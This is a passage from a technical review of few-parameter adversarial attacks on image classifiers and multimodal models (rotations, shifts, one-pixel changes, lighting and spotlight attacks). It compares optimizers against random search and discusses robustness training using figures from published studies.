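A gradient method can therefore beat random search with six parameters, but it had two advantages here. It started from the best of 300 random poses, so it had already sampled the whole space before its first gradient step. It also used more queries. Alcorn and colleagues wrote each angle as a cosine and a sine, which made nine numbers and required 18 renderings per step, or 1,800 in 100 steps. Random search started from a similar sample but drew only one new pose per step.

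The special renderer's gradients were noisy, and its pictures differed slightly from the others, so the 32% isn't directly comparable. The result still suggests that having a formula for the gradient doesn't guarantee that the gradient is useful.

### Making the search easier by adding parameters

Extra parameters might help a search that gets stuck because the rule permits too few changes. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, combined rotation and shift with a flow field, which gives every pixel its own small displacement. Six numbers control the overall transformation, which can also stretch and shear the picture. The flow field adds two numbers per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Gradient ascent adjusts all 2,054 together, with separate step sizes for the two parts.

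Sun and colleagues' plots of the combined loss look much smoother than the surfaces for rotation and shift alone. The surface curves upwards near the starting point and forms a single rounded peak after the search. They conclude that the flow field largely removes the obstacle that Engstrom and colleagues found. This fits the chain-rule argument, since changing the flow field can increase the loss even where small changes to the six numbers alone cannot.

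The evidence is thin, however, because a surface plot shows only two of the 2,054 directions, and the landscape could be rough along others. Sun and colleagues don't report whether gradient ascent succeeds more often with the flow field than with rotation and shift alone. Even if it does, the flow field might be causing the errors by itself, because it can fool a classifier without any rotation. The combined attack no longer has few parameters, so it helps explain why gradients fail with few parameters but doesn't make them work in that setting.

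Alcorn and colleagues found a similar effect when they used the special renderer and replaced the object's single rotation with a chain of up to 50 rotations, each with its own parameters. A chain of rotations is equivalent to a single rotation, so this added no new pictures to the search. Even so, the search reached the target label more often and in fewer steps with longer chains. Part of the benefit may come from larger steps, because 50 small rotations in the same direction add up to a large one.

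### How a gradient attack can misjudge a classifier

Training against pixel changes gave little protection against rotations and shifts. Under grid search, the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 6.0% accuracy, compared with 2.8% for the standard one, and the pixel-trained MNIST classifier did far worse than the standard one. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

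On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent reduced the pixel-trained classifier's accuracy to 33.2% but the standard one's only to 62.7%, so the pixel-trained classifier appears much more fragile. But grid search shows that both are fragile and that the pixel-trained one is slightly less so. Pixel training may have smoothed the loss enough for gradient ascent to find errors that it misses on the standard classifier.

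This casts some doubt on the fundamental trade-off that Sun and colleagues report between resistance to pixel attacks and resistance to rotation and shift. On CIFAR-10, their pixel-trained network averaged 19% accuracy under rotation-type attacks of various strengths, while the standard network averaged 57%. But they searched for those attacks with gradients, so some of the gap may reflect how easily gradients find attacks on each network. The trade-off could still be real on MNIST, where the pixel-trained classifier is also weaker under grid search.

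Later work confirms that pixel training leaves geometric weaknesses. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tried to prove that pixel-trained networks withstand small camera movements. For a camera tilt of up to 5 degrees, it certified only 5% of the MNIST cases and 10% of the CIFAR-10 cases. (A missing certificate doesn't always mean that an error exists.)

The weakness of gradient ascent also affected how Engstrom and colleagues defended their models. They wanted to train on the worst transformation of each picture, but grid search was too slow and gradients were unreliable, so they used the worst of ten random draws. Training this way and taking a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of the input raised accuracy under grid search from 26% to 98% on MNIST, from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet.

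### Tests on other classifiers

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and SVHN (photos of house numbers). One CIFAR-10 classifier was 91.8% accurate without an attack, 89.9% under gradient ascent and 69.7% under grid search. Grid search also reduced accuracy more than gradient ascent on the other two datasets.

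This test put gradient ascent at a greater disadvantage than the original test did, because the attack took only five steps and Yang and colleagues had trained these classifiers against that same attack. That training still made the classifiers more resistant to grid search, and in some of their set-ups it worked better than training on the worst of ten draws. A gradient search can therefore find useful training pictures even if it rarely finds the worst ones.

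*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, a newer kind of network than those in the original study. The tests allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of about 22 pixels and size changes of 10%. The strongest classifier fell from 85.6% to 65.6% accuracy and the weakest from 64.4% to 10.6%, so errors of this kind persist in newer networks. But the tests included no gradient attack, so they don't show whether gradient ascent also fails on transformers.

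They did compare global methods on one network with an accuracy of 74%. With rotation alone, random draws and a grid both reduced accuracy to 58%. With all four parameters, 8,000 random draws reduced it to 49% and a grid of 100,000 points reduced it to 46%. Their own method, which is related to DIRECT-L, an algorithm that divides the search space into boxes, also gave 46% with about 1,300 queries. However, this method counts a picture as safe only if its estimated bound rules out an error.

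### Which optimizers the claim covers

With three or four parameters, the claim that almost any optimizer works holds for methods that sample the whole range, such as grids and random draws, and for population methods on the lens scratches. L-BFGS, a local method, was generally weaker on the scratches.

Methods that sample widely can still fail when there are more parameters. DIRECT-L found almost no successful attacks in the standard chair scenes, which had 13 parameters. Dividing each parameter's range into thirds gives 3¹³ (about 1.6 million) boxes, more than the million queries available. CMA-ES, a population method, also failed on the adversarially trained chair networks.

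A local method belongs on the list of successful optimizers only if the loss is smooth enough to lead it to a high peak, or if it restarts often. Running a local method from ten random starting points can't do worse than testing those ten points alone, provided the attacker keeps the best setting found at any point. But ten runs of 200 steps take 2,000 gradient calculations, while the grid for rotations and shifts needs only 775 queries. Restarts make more sense at nine parameters, where a fine grid needs too many queries.

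## Is the small number of parameters really the cause?

If different optimizers get similar results because an attack has few parameters, their results should differ more as the attacker adds parameters. A fair test would vary only the number of parameters and keep the classifier, pictures, permitted size of the change, definition of success and query budget the same. Real attacks rarely differ only in their number of parameters. Few-parameter attacks usually permit much larger changes than pixel attacks do, their designers may have picked changes that align well with the classifier's gradients, and most of them count any wrong label as a success. Any of these can increase the fraction of permitted changes that fool the classifier. Once that fraction is large enough, almost every optimizer succeeds, regardless of the number of parameters.

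### Seven optimizers with every pixel free

Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven optimizers on attacks with many parameters (3,072 on CIFAR-10 and 150,528 on ImageNet). The optimizers were a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution, the Grey Wolf Optimizer (which pulls every candidate towards the three best) and INFO (which builds new candidates from weighted averages of old ones). Each used default settings, a population of 500 and up to 500 generations. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven, with a light penalty on the size of the change (α = 0.1). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.2 allows a shift of up to 51 levels out of 255.

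| Limit per value (ε) | CIFAR-10, 3,072 parameters | ImageNet, 150,528 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% to 4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 26% to 61% | 50% to 90% |
| 0.2 | 53% to 97% | 85% to 100% |

At a limit of 0.2, the optimizers differ by 44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by only 15 on ImageNet, where the attack has 49 times as many parameters. If having few parameters made the optimizers perform alike, the difference would be larger on ImageNet. At a limit of 0.01, the optimizers perform almost identically on both datasets because nearly every attack fails.

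Every CIFAR-10 success rate is a multiple of 1/77 and every ImageNet rate a multiple of 1/20, so the rates apparently rest on only 77 and 20 pictures. The ImageNet gap between 85% and 100% is then three pictures, and two equally good optimizers would differ by at least that much in about 23% of such comparisons. The CIFAR-10 gap is 34 pictures, which is too many for chance. The two columns also differ in more than the number of parameters. ImageNet has 1,000 labels instead of ten, and Zarzecki and Arabas think this is one reason its pictures were easier to attack.

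### How much random noise achieves

Zarzecki and Arabas also report how many "queries" each optimizer needed before its first success. Without the penalty on size, the average on CIFAR-10 was exactly 1.0, with no variation, for every optimizer that succeeded at all. This figure probably counts generations rather than single queries, so a success at step 1 may have taken 500 queries or more. Differential evolution fooled 46 pictures at the 0.2 limit. If the figure counted single queries, the first random pattern would have fooled all 46 and the next 499 would have fooled none of the others, which would be very strange.

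The search starts from random noise, with each value drawn evenly between −ε and ε. This noise has a root-mean-square strength of ε/√3, or 0.115 when ε is at its limit of 0.2. For five of the seven optimizers, the successful changes on CIFAR-10 had an average strength between 0.111 and 0.121, so they were probably little more than the starting noise. These five optimizers succeeded on 53% to 57% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 85% to 90% of the ImageNet pictures, again almost always at the first step.

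The Grey Wolf Optimizer was the exception. It did worst, with 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, and also made the smallest changes. Its successful changes had a strength of only 0.066, about what averaging three independent noise patterns gives (0.2/3 = 0.067).

With the light penalty, the genetic algorithm reached 97% on CIFAR-10, about 40 points more than noise seems to achieve, so guided search helped there. On ImageNet, every optimizer first succeeded within four generations on average. Noise probably accounts for most of this agreement between optimizers, though Zarzecki and Arabas report no test of random noise alone.

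Some of these results are odd. Without the penalty on size, no optimizer succeeded on any more CIFAR-10 pictures after the first generation, although each had hundreds more generations to try. When the penalty was added, the Grey Wolf Optimizer's successful changes became more than twice as strong. Zarzecki and Arabas say the task is to minimize the objective, but their tables mark higher values as better, so some searches may have run in the wrong direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the changes found by SHADE, a version of differential evolution, did shrink as the penalty grew. Still, the range from 53% to 97% is weak evidence about how well these optimizers search a large space.

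### Why a large change makes any search easy

A short calculation shows how noise can succeed in 150,528 dimensions. Suppose the classifier's boundary is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance D from the picture. Add noise whose values are independent, with mean zero and strength s. The noise moves the picture towards the boundary by an amount that is roughly normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. One random pattern therefore causes an error with probability

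p = P(Z > D/s),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula. More pixels make each random direction less well aligned with the gradient, but they also make the noise longer, and the two effects cancel.

The estimate from universal perturbations puts the norm of the smallest adversarial change for a typical ImageNet picture at about 52 on the scale from 0 to 255, so D is about 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.2, p is about 3.9%, and 76 random patterns give a 95% chance of an error. With ε = 0.1, p falls to about 0.02%, and the attacker needs roughly 14,500 patterns for the same chance. With ε = 0.01, the boundary is 35 standard deviations away, and random guessing will not reach it. Blind search therefore goes from easy to hopeless as ε shrinks, even though k stays at 150,528.

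The flat boundary is a simplification, but the unpenalized ImageNet results show a similar pattern. The optimizers other than Grey Wolf had success rates of 85% to 100% at a limit of 0.2, 50% to 60% at 0.1 and zero at 0.01.

Many few-parameter attacks, such as rotations and patches of light, make large changes to the input, so the size of the change is a serious alternative explanation for why they are easy. Attacks that have few parameters and make small changes are useful for testing whether the number of parameters matters in its own right.

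### One-pixel attacks

The one-pixel attack has five parameters and, in the ℓ2 norm, can make only a small change. Su and colleagues used differential evolution to push each picture towards particular wrong labels. They succeeded for at least one label on 68% of CIFAR-10 pictures but on only 16% of ImageNet pictures. The number of parameters was the same in both cases. But one pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 picture and a fifty-thousandth of an ImageNet one, so the relative size of the change differs by a factor of about 49. (The networks and the numbers of labels differ too.)

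Roith and colleagues compared five optimizers on the one-pixel attack, using 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. Each optimizer had 10,000 queries per picture, or 40,000 on AlexNet, an older network. An attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label.

| Optimizer | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Consensus-based optimization | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
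| (1+1)-evolution strategy with occasional long jumps | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Consensus hopping | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Natural evolution strategies | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

(Consensus hopping redraws all its candidates around their weighted average at every step.)

With only five parameters, the best optimizer fooled AlexNet on nine times as many pictures as the worst. This is strong evidence that having few parameters is not enough to make optimizers agree. However, the success rates of differential evolution and consensus-based optimization are within half a percentage point of each other on every network. Both may be close to the highest attainable rate, in which case most pictures have no one-pixel change that fools the network.

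The two weakest methods probably failed because of how they sample. In most of these experiments, they estimated gradients from random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.001 of the picture's width, which is less than a quarter of a pixel on a picture 224 pixels wide. Most samples therefore land on the pixel where the search already is and give no information about other locations. Larger shifts might have worked much better. The (1+1)-strategy took about 30 queries per success on Inception and VGG-16, which suggests that it either found an error almost at once or got stuck.

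Clare, Marques and Correia (2024), in *Evolutionary Adversarial One-Pixel Attacks*, compared differential evolution, a genetic algorithm and CMA-ES on CIFAR-10. They measured success rates, the number of evaluations, how many different errors each method found per picture, and how much of the search space it explored. They conclude that evolutionary methods can find errors even when limited to one pixel, which supports the weak version of the claim. Their code also includes a random attack, a control that many other comparisons lack.

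On CIFAR-10, exhaustive search is a realistic alternative. If each colour channel takes only its lowest or highest value, there are 8 colours and 1,024 positions, or 8,192 settings. That is about a fifth of the queries that Su and colleagues allowed differential evolution. Roith and colleagues point out that the same search takes 401,408 queries on ImageNet.

### Four attacks on one network

Roith and colleagues ran the same optimizers on several other kinds of attack, with parameter counts from five to several thousand. This allows a comparison in which the network stays the same. All the success rates below are for Inception v3, and any wrong label counted:

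| What the attacker changes | Parameters | Largest possible ℓ2 change | Natural evolution strategies | Consensus-based optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 5 | 1.7 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Positions and sizes of 50 squares | 150 | 19.4 | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| Strengths of the broadest wave patterns | 2,352 | 3.0 | 68.7% | 19.6% |
| A low-resolution pattern, enlarged to fit | 7,500 at 50 × 50 | 19.4 | 98.4% | 98.5% |

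(The squares and the low-resolution patterns may change each value by at most 0.05, and 0.05 × √150,528 = 19.4. The low-resolution count is for the 50 by 50 pattern that Roith and colleagues show as an example.)

The gap between the optimizers doesn't grow steadily with the number of parameters. It is 5 points with five parameters, 9 with 150, 49 with 2,352 and nearly zero for the low-resolution attack. The permitted size of the change predicts success better than the number of parameters does. For example, consensus-based optimization does worse with 2,352 wave strengths than with 150 squares, and the squares can make a much larger change.

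The low-resolution attack is the clearest case in which different optimizers all succeed even though the parameter space is not small. Roith and colleagues list results for five methods, including CMA-ES and a simplified version of it from an earlier study, and each method succeeded at least 97% of the time on each of three networks. On VGG-16, half of the successes of consensus-based optimization took no more than ten queries. It started with 50 random candidates, so at that point it had hardly begun to improve them. Blocky random patterns of this strength must therefore already fool the network on many pictures.

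### Better directions and better trial steps

The effects of size and alignment are hard to separate, because a better-aligned change can be smaller and still cause an error. The low-resolution patterns are large, and they are also well aligned because they consist mostly of the low frequencies to which these networks are sensitive.

Roith and colleagues' work with squares suggests that good search directions can outweigh a thousandfold increase in the number of parameters. They cite an observation from *Square Attack* that convolutional networks are particularly vulnerable to square-shaped changes. In a second version of their attack, they used consensus-based optimization to search all 150,528 values instead of 150 parameters, but made every random step a square. The success rate on Inception rose from 79.1% to 98.8%. They also reduced the population from 50 to 10 and changed another setting,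 so the squares may not explain the whole increase.

How an optimizer takes its steps also matters. In the attack with wave patterns, consensus-based optimization at first changed all 2,352 strengths at every step. When Roith and colleagues made each random step change only one strength, the method's success rate on Inception rose from 19.6% to 59.1%. The attack's parameters and size limit stayed the same, so most of the 49-point gap in the table came from how this one method chose its trials.

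### An easy definition of success

When any wrong label counts as a success, an attacker only needs to move the picture across the nearest decision boundary, and some pictures start near one. Roith and colleagues show a photograph that the network labelled "cup" with a probability of just 27%. Changing two pixels turned the label into "consommé". They add that this change of label isn't an extreme mistake in meaning, but the attack counts as a full success.

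A targeted attack, which must produce one chosen label, is much harder. In the low-resolution attack on Inception, natural evolution strategies averaged 1,388 queries per success when any wrong label counted and 10,164 when the label was chosen. Consensus-based optimization went from 417 to 14,478, so it needed fewer queries than evolution strategies in the first test and more in the second. Their success rates remained within two points of each other, but only because Roith and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries per picture. The parameters and the limit on size were the same in both tests, so the definition of success changed both the difficulty and the ranking.

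The tile attack of Willmott and colleagues shows that the definition of success can also determine how many parameters an attack needs. They looked for one repeated tile that would fool a classifier on most pictures. When any wrong label counted as success, CMA-ES worked best on ImageNet with 27 parameters and fooled four of five networks on 61% to 72% of pictures. Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen label, generally failed with small tiles. They needed 1,200 or 3,072 parameters and millions of queries, and succeeded on 21% to 52% of pictures.

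Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, found the same dependence on difficulty when they compared CMA-ES with two evolution strategies that keep only one candidate at a time. All three fooled the networks easily in most cases, and their results differed in the harder set-ups.

A success rate can become meaningless if nothing limits the size of the change. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026) attack classifiers that return only a label. Their version of CMA-ES enlarges its random changes until one causes an error, then spends the rest of its queries making the change smaller. It succeeds on 100% of pictures because even a badly distorted picture counts as a success. Duwe and colleagues therefore compare attacks by how small a change each attack reaches over 30,000 queries.

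By that measure, the ranking depends heavily on the network. On ResNet-50, their attack scores about 108,000 (lower is better), and a rival that follows the curve of the boundary scores 378,000. On a vision transformer, their attack scores 214,000 and the rival 103,000. Both networks take pictures of the same size, so the number of parameters can't explain the reversal, and something about the boundaries must differ.

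### Changing the number of parameters directly

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to isolating the effect of the number of parameters. They used generative networks that edit a photograph of a face through a few settings, such as apparent age or the shape of the nose. They attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female and is 99.7% accurate on unedited photographs. They compared a gradient search with the most damaging of ten random draws on 500 pictures. The table gives the classifier's remaining accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

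| What the attacker edits | Parameters | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 1 | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 1 | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 1 | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Three attributes, one network (three sets) | 3 | 1% to 3% | 81% to 89% |
| Three attributes, three networks in a row (two sets) | 3 | 18% to 20% | 56% to 93% |
| Five attributes, a different type of network | 5 | 70.4% | 32.8% |
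| The same five and eyebrows | 6 | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Even with a single parameter, gradient search beats random draws by 37 to 76 points, unlike in the tests with rotations. If all pictures were alike and ten draws fooled only a tenth of them, about 1% of settings would cause failure, which is surprisingly small for one parameter. The gradient search may instead have gone beyond the range from which the random draws came, since the published algorithm has no step that brings a setting back into its range. In that case, it may have done better by making larger edits.

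Joshi and colleagues write that restricting an attacker to a few semantic parameters makes attacks less effective than pixel attacks. Their comparison with real pixel attacks only partly supports this. The best three-attribute attack left the classifier with 1% accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which can change every pixel, left it with 0%, but two other pixel attacks left it with 26% and 92%. Those two must have searched badly, because each pixel value could change by up to 1.74, which is more than the whole range if values run from 0 to 1 and most of it if they run from −1 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom could almost replace the face with a different one.

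Their small artificial experiment gives better evidence. They trained a network on noisy 10 by 10 pictures of digits and restricted the attacker to k directions. The more directions the attacker had, the lower the classifier's accuracy fell. They also proved an upper limit on the error rate of a linear classifier for two classes. In simplified notation, it is

exp(−(m − k·c·a·ε)² / 2σ²).

Here m measures how well the classifier separates the classes, σ is the spread of the data, and ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel value. The strongest alignment between the classifier and any one permitted direction is a, and c depends on the shape of the directions. The limit holds when k·c·a·ε is at most m.

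This formula multiplies dimension, alignment and size. If a and c stay the same, an attacker with half as many directions can compensate by making changes twice as large. The formula is only an upper limit for a very simple classifier, but it goes against the idea that these attacks succeed because they have few parameters.

Fewer parameters can still make the search easier. Duwe and colleagues consider it infeasible to search all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture when the classifier returns only labels, so they search patterns of 588 or 768 values and enlarge them. The best number of parameters also depends on the optimizer. In the tile attack, CMA-ES did best with 27 parameters, while a method that estimates gradients did best with 192. Lemeire and colleagues' radar reflectors did worse with some extra parameters and better with others.

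But a larger query budget can narrow the gap between optimizers even when the number of parameters stays the same. Willmott and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with a tile of 49 numbers. With 1,000 pictures to query, CMA-ES succeeded 50% of the time and the gradient-estimating method 89%. With 60,000 pictures, the rates were 84% and 90%. The gradient-estimating method queried each picture twice, so it made twice as many queries as CMA-ES in both cases.

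An attacker can cover a space of two or three parameters with a fine grid, but not a space of thousands, even with large changes. If a search of the larger space fails, the classifier may be robust or the optimizer may have missed an error.

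## What does a successful few-parameter attack show about a classifier's robustness?

The last step of the argument is that a successful attack reveals the classifier's weakness to structured changes. The strength of this conclusion depends partly on how hard the optimizer had to search and partly on whether a person would still give the changed picture its original label.

### From search effort to failing fraction

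With random search the inference is simple, because success depends only on the failing fraction p. A picture's chance of failing within n draws is at most np. So if random search fools a share s of the pictures within n draws, their average failing fraction is at least s/n. For example, ten random rotations and shifts fooled the standard ImageNet classifier of Engstrom and colleagues on 37% of pictures, which implies an average failing fraction of at least 3.7%. (A single draw fooled it on 17%, so the true average is well above this minimum.)

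A successful attack on a single picture is weaker evidence. If the picture's failing fraction were below 0.25%, 20 random draws would find an error less than 5% of the time. An attacker who succeeds within 20 draws can therefore be fairly confident that the fraction is larger, but only if they chose the picture in advance. Someone who tries 1,000 pictures with a failing fraction of 0.1% each can expect about 20 of them to fail within 20 draws, and could present only those as examples.

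If the failing fraction is sizeable, ordinary variation can cause the same errors, provided it covers the same range. Suppose an attacker may tilt a picture by up to 30 degrees in either direction, and the classifier errs only beyond 25 degrees, so the failing fraction is 17%. If the tilt of real photographs is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 degrees, only about one in 1.7 million is tilted more than 25 degrees. If the errors lay between 5 and 10 degrees in either direction instead, the failing fraction would still be 17%, but the classifier would fail on 27% of photographs.

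A long guided search can succeed even when the classifier fails in only a billionth of the parameter space, because an optimizer can find a region that small. The search may also take long when the failing region is large, if the optimizer starts badly or follows a misleading loss. Estimating the failing fraction therefore requires random draws as well.

### When random draws find nothing

If n independent, uniform draws of the attack's parameters on one picture all leave the classifier correct, the fraction of parameter settings that cause an error is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because when that fraction is p, about 3/p draws give a 95% chance of finding an error. The bound is about 1% after 300 draws without an error and 0.1% after 3,000.

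This bound applies to one picture at a time. In a large test set, a few pictures with larger failing regions will survive every draw by luck. To cover N pictures at once, the 3 (which is −ln 0.05) becomes ln(N/0.05), or 9.9 for 1,000 pictures. If all 1,000 survive 300 draws each, their failing fractions are all below about 3.3%.

The bound also becomes less reassuring as the number of parameters grows. A box that spans half of each parameter's range fills 12.5% of a three-parameter space, and 300 draws are almost certain to hit it. In a nine-parameter space, such a box fills only 0.2%, and 300 draws miss it 56% of the time. An attacker with a good optimizer might still find the box easily.

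Guided queries don't give such a bound, because an optimizer concentrates them where the loss looks high. In the chair scenes of Nugent and Deng, the genetic algorithm's worst loss averaged 4.70 over five networks. The worst loss in a million random draws averaged 0.57, so it can't have exceeded 2.85 on any network. By the 3/n bound, scenes with a loss above 2.85 fill less than about three millionths of the parameter space. An attacker could use such a scene deliberately, but furniture and lighting that varied evenly over the same ranges would almost never produce one.

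### A spotlight that fails the robot at random

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, report a case at the other extreme. They shone a simulated spotlight on the workspace of a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. The spotlight had six parameters: three for its colour and one each for intensity, height and beam angle.

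Under normal lighting, the robot succeeded in 81%, 89% and 58% of attempts on three groups of tasks. With a new random spotlight for each attempt, it succeeded in 15%, 8% and 22%. If all the remaining successes would also have succeeded under normal lighting, random spotlights ruined 81%, 91% and 62% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. These figures directly estimate the average failing fraction, which is very large. An optimized spotlight reduced success to 0% on all three groups, so guided search mainly helped by finding fixed settings that made every attempt fail.

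The spotlight could take any colour, including ones that most rooms wouldn't produce, so the result doesn't show that the robot fails under ordinary lamps. It also doesn't show that the robot is especially vulnerable to light. Watanabe and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which four such models succeeded in at least 90% of the standard tasks but in almost none after small changes to the tasks or the objects' positions. They comment that, in these circumstances, "any attacks may succeed".

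### A triangle of light on four CLIP models

In the nine-parameter attack of Zhao and colleagues, the failing fraction is harder to estimate. They attacked four versions of CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a picture matches a written label. The test used 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with ten photographs for each of 30 kinds of object. The model had to choose from 80 labels. The table gives its accuracy in percent, with results for three other lighting attacks on the same models:

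| Attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Natural Light Attack | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow Attack | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Illumination Transformation Attack | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Triangle of light | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The triangle fooled the models on 63% to 88% of the pictures that they had classified correctly. The natural-light and shadow attacks also have few parameters, but the first lowered accuracy by only 0 to 3 percentage points and the second by only 3 to 16. Having few parameters is therefore not enough to make an attack succeed, even on models that another few-parameter attack fools easily. The comparison can't isolate the reason, because the attacks change the pictures by different amounts. For instance, a shadow can only darken a picture, while the triangle can be any colour.

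Zhao and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm with a population of 50 for up to 200 generations, or at most about 10,000 queries per picture, and stopped as soon as the label changed. They don't report a random search, so we can't tell for how many pictures one of the first 50 random triangles changed the label.

In their test of different objectives, the models kept 44%, 40%, 53% and 16% accuracy when the genetic algorithm simply minimized the probability of the correct label. Accuracy dropped to the lower figures in the table when the objective used the logarithm of that probability and also rewarded uncertainty across all the labels. The objective can't affect the first random generation, so its guidance of the later search must have decided the outcome on at least 5% to 17% of the pictures. Under the simpler objective, those pictures had survived 50 random triangles, which suggests that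 most of their failing fractions were below 3/50, or 6%. The other successes may have needed far less searching.

The attack also worked on larger models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. Zhao and colleagues optimized the triangles against CLIP, then gave the same pictures to six of these models without any further search. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the share it marked correct fell by 38 to 57 percentage points. These results aren't fully independent evidence, because the larger models use the same kind of image encoder that the attack targeted.

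### Why resistance to pixel changes may not carry over

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) use simplified pictures to explain why pixel training gives so little protection against rotations and shifts. Each picture has one informative pixel, many weak ones, and a label of +1 or −1.

Suppose the informative pixel equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each of 1,000 weak pixels equals 0.063 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that reads only the informative pixel is right 98% of the time, and so is one that takes the sign of the sum of all the pixels.

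An attacker who changes every pixel by up to 0.126 hardly affects the informative pixel, so the classifier that uses it still has 96% accuracy. But the attack reverses the sign of every weak pixel's average value, so the accuracy of the classifier that uses their total drops to about 2%.

Shifting the picture has the opposite effect. The classifier that uses the total is unaffected, because a shift doesn't change the total as long as no pixels leave the picture. The other classifier reads the informative pixel from a fixed position. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, the attacker can choose which of 49 pixels ends up there. At least one of them almost always has the wrong sign, so accuracy falls to nearly zero.

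Tramèr and Boneh proved that a more complicated classifier can't escape this conflict. For pictures of this kind, the average of the error rates under the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where N is the number of places to which the spatial attack can move the informative pixel. When N is large, a classifier with almost no errors under one attack must therefore fail almost always under the other. They point out that such pictures are far simpler than real ones, so the theorem shows how a conflict can arise but not that one must arise for photographs.

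In the spotlight experiment, a model gained resistance by giving up a feature. Watanabe and colleagues trained a second robot model on pictures with randomly altered colours, and the spotlight then had almost no effect in simulation. On a physical robot, however, this kind of training led the model to ignore colour. When told which of two balls to pick up, red or blue, it succeeded at most 48.8% of the time, about the same as choosing at random. A model without the colour training succeeded 78.8% of the time.

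### How training on one change affects the other

Tramèr and Boneh also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against each kind of change. The pixel attack could alter each value by up to 4 levels out of 255, and the spatial attack could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Rotation and shift | Either attack |
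|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Pixel changes | 92.0 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| The worse of the two for each picture | 93.1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 |

Each kind of training protects against its own attack but does almost nothing against the other. This is good evidence that weakness to rotation is a separate problem rather than a symptom of general fragility. The standard classifier can't provide this evidence because it fails under both attacks.

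The conflict is much milder than in the simplified pictures. Compared with training on each change alone, training on both lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points under the pixel attack and 7.3 points under rotation and shift. But a classifier that resists the attacks separately may not resist them together. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker pixel change with a smaller rotation and shift, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

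In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) let the attacker use both changes at full strength. They trained one CIFAR-10 classifier on the worse of the two changes. It kept 49.9% accuracy when the attacker could use only one change at a time, but 14.3% when the attacker rotated and shifted each picture and then changed its pixels. A classifier also trained on combined changes kept 35.3% against the combined attack.

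Studies disagree about whether pixel training makes rotation attacks slightly more or less successful. In tests by Rowe and colleagues, a pixel-trained classifier had 18.5% accuracy under rotation and shift, compared with 25.9% for an undefended one. After adjusting for the classifiers' different accuracy without an attack, the attack's success rate rose from 72% to 78% with pixel training. In the table above, it fell from 94% to 90%, and Engstrom and colleagues also found a small improvement on CIFAR-10. Because the effects are small and the networks, training methods and search grids differed, the results are best read as little or no transfer.

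### Is there a trade-off?

Most of these tests looked for the worst rotation of each picture. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?*, used random rotations instead, which are closer to ordinary variation. They also proved a trade-off for a simplified kind of picture. Let p be the probability that the one feature a pixel attacker can't alter points to the correct label. If a classifier has accuracy of at least 1 − η after a random spatial change, its accuracy under the pixel attack is at most

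1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p.

With η = 5%, this limit is 37% if p is 0.6 but 89% if p is 0.9. The trade-off is severe only when the feature that survives pixel attacks is unreliable. Nobody knows what value of p describes real photographs.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 allowed pixel changes of up to 8 levels and random rotations of up to 180 degrees. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
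|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
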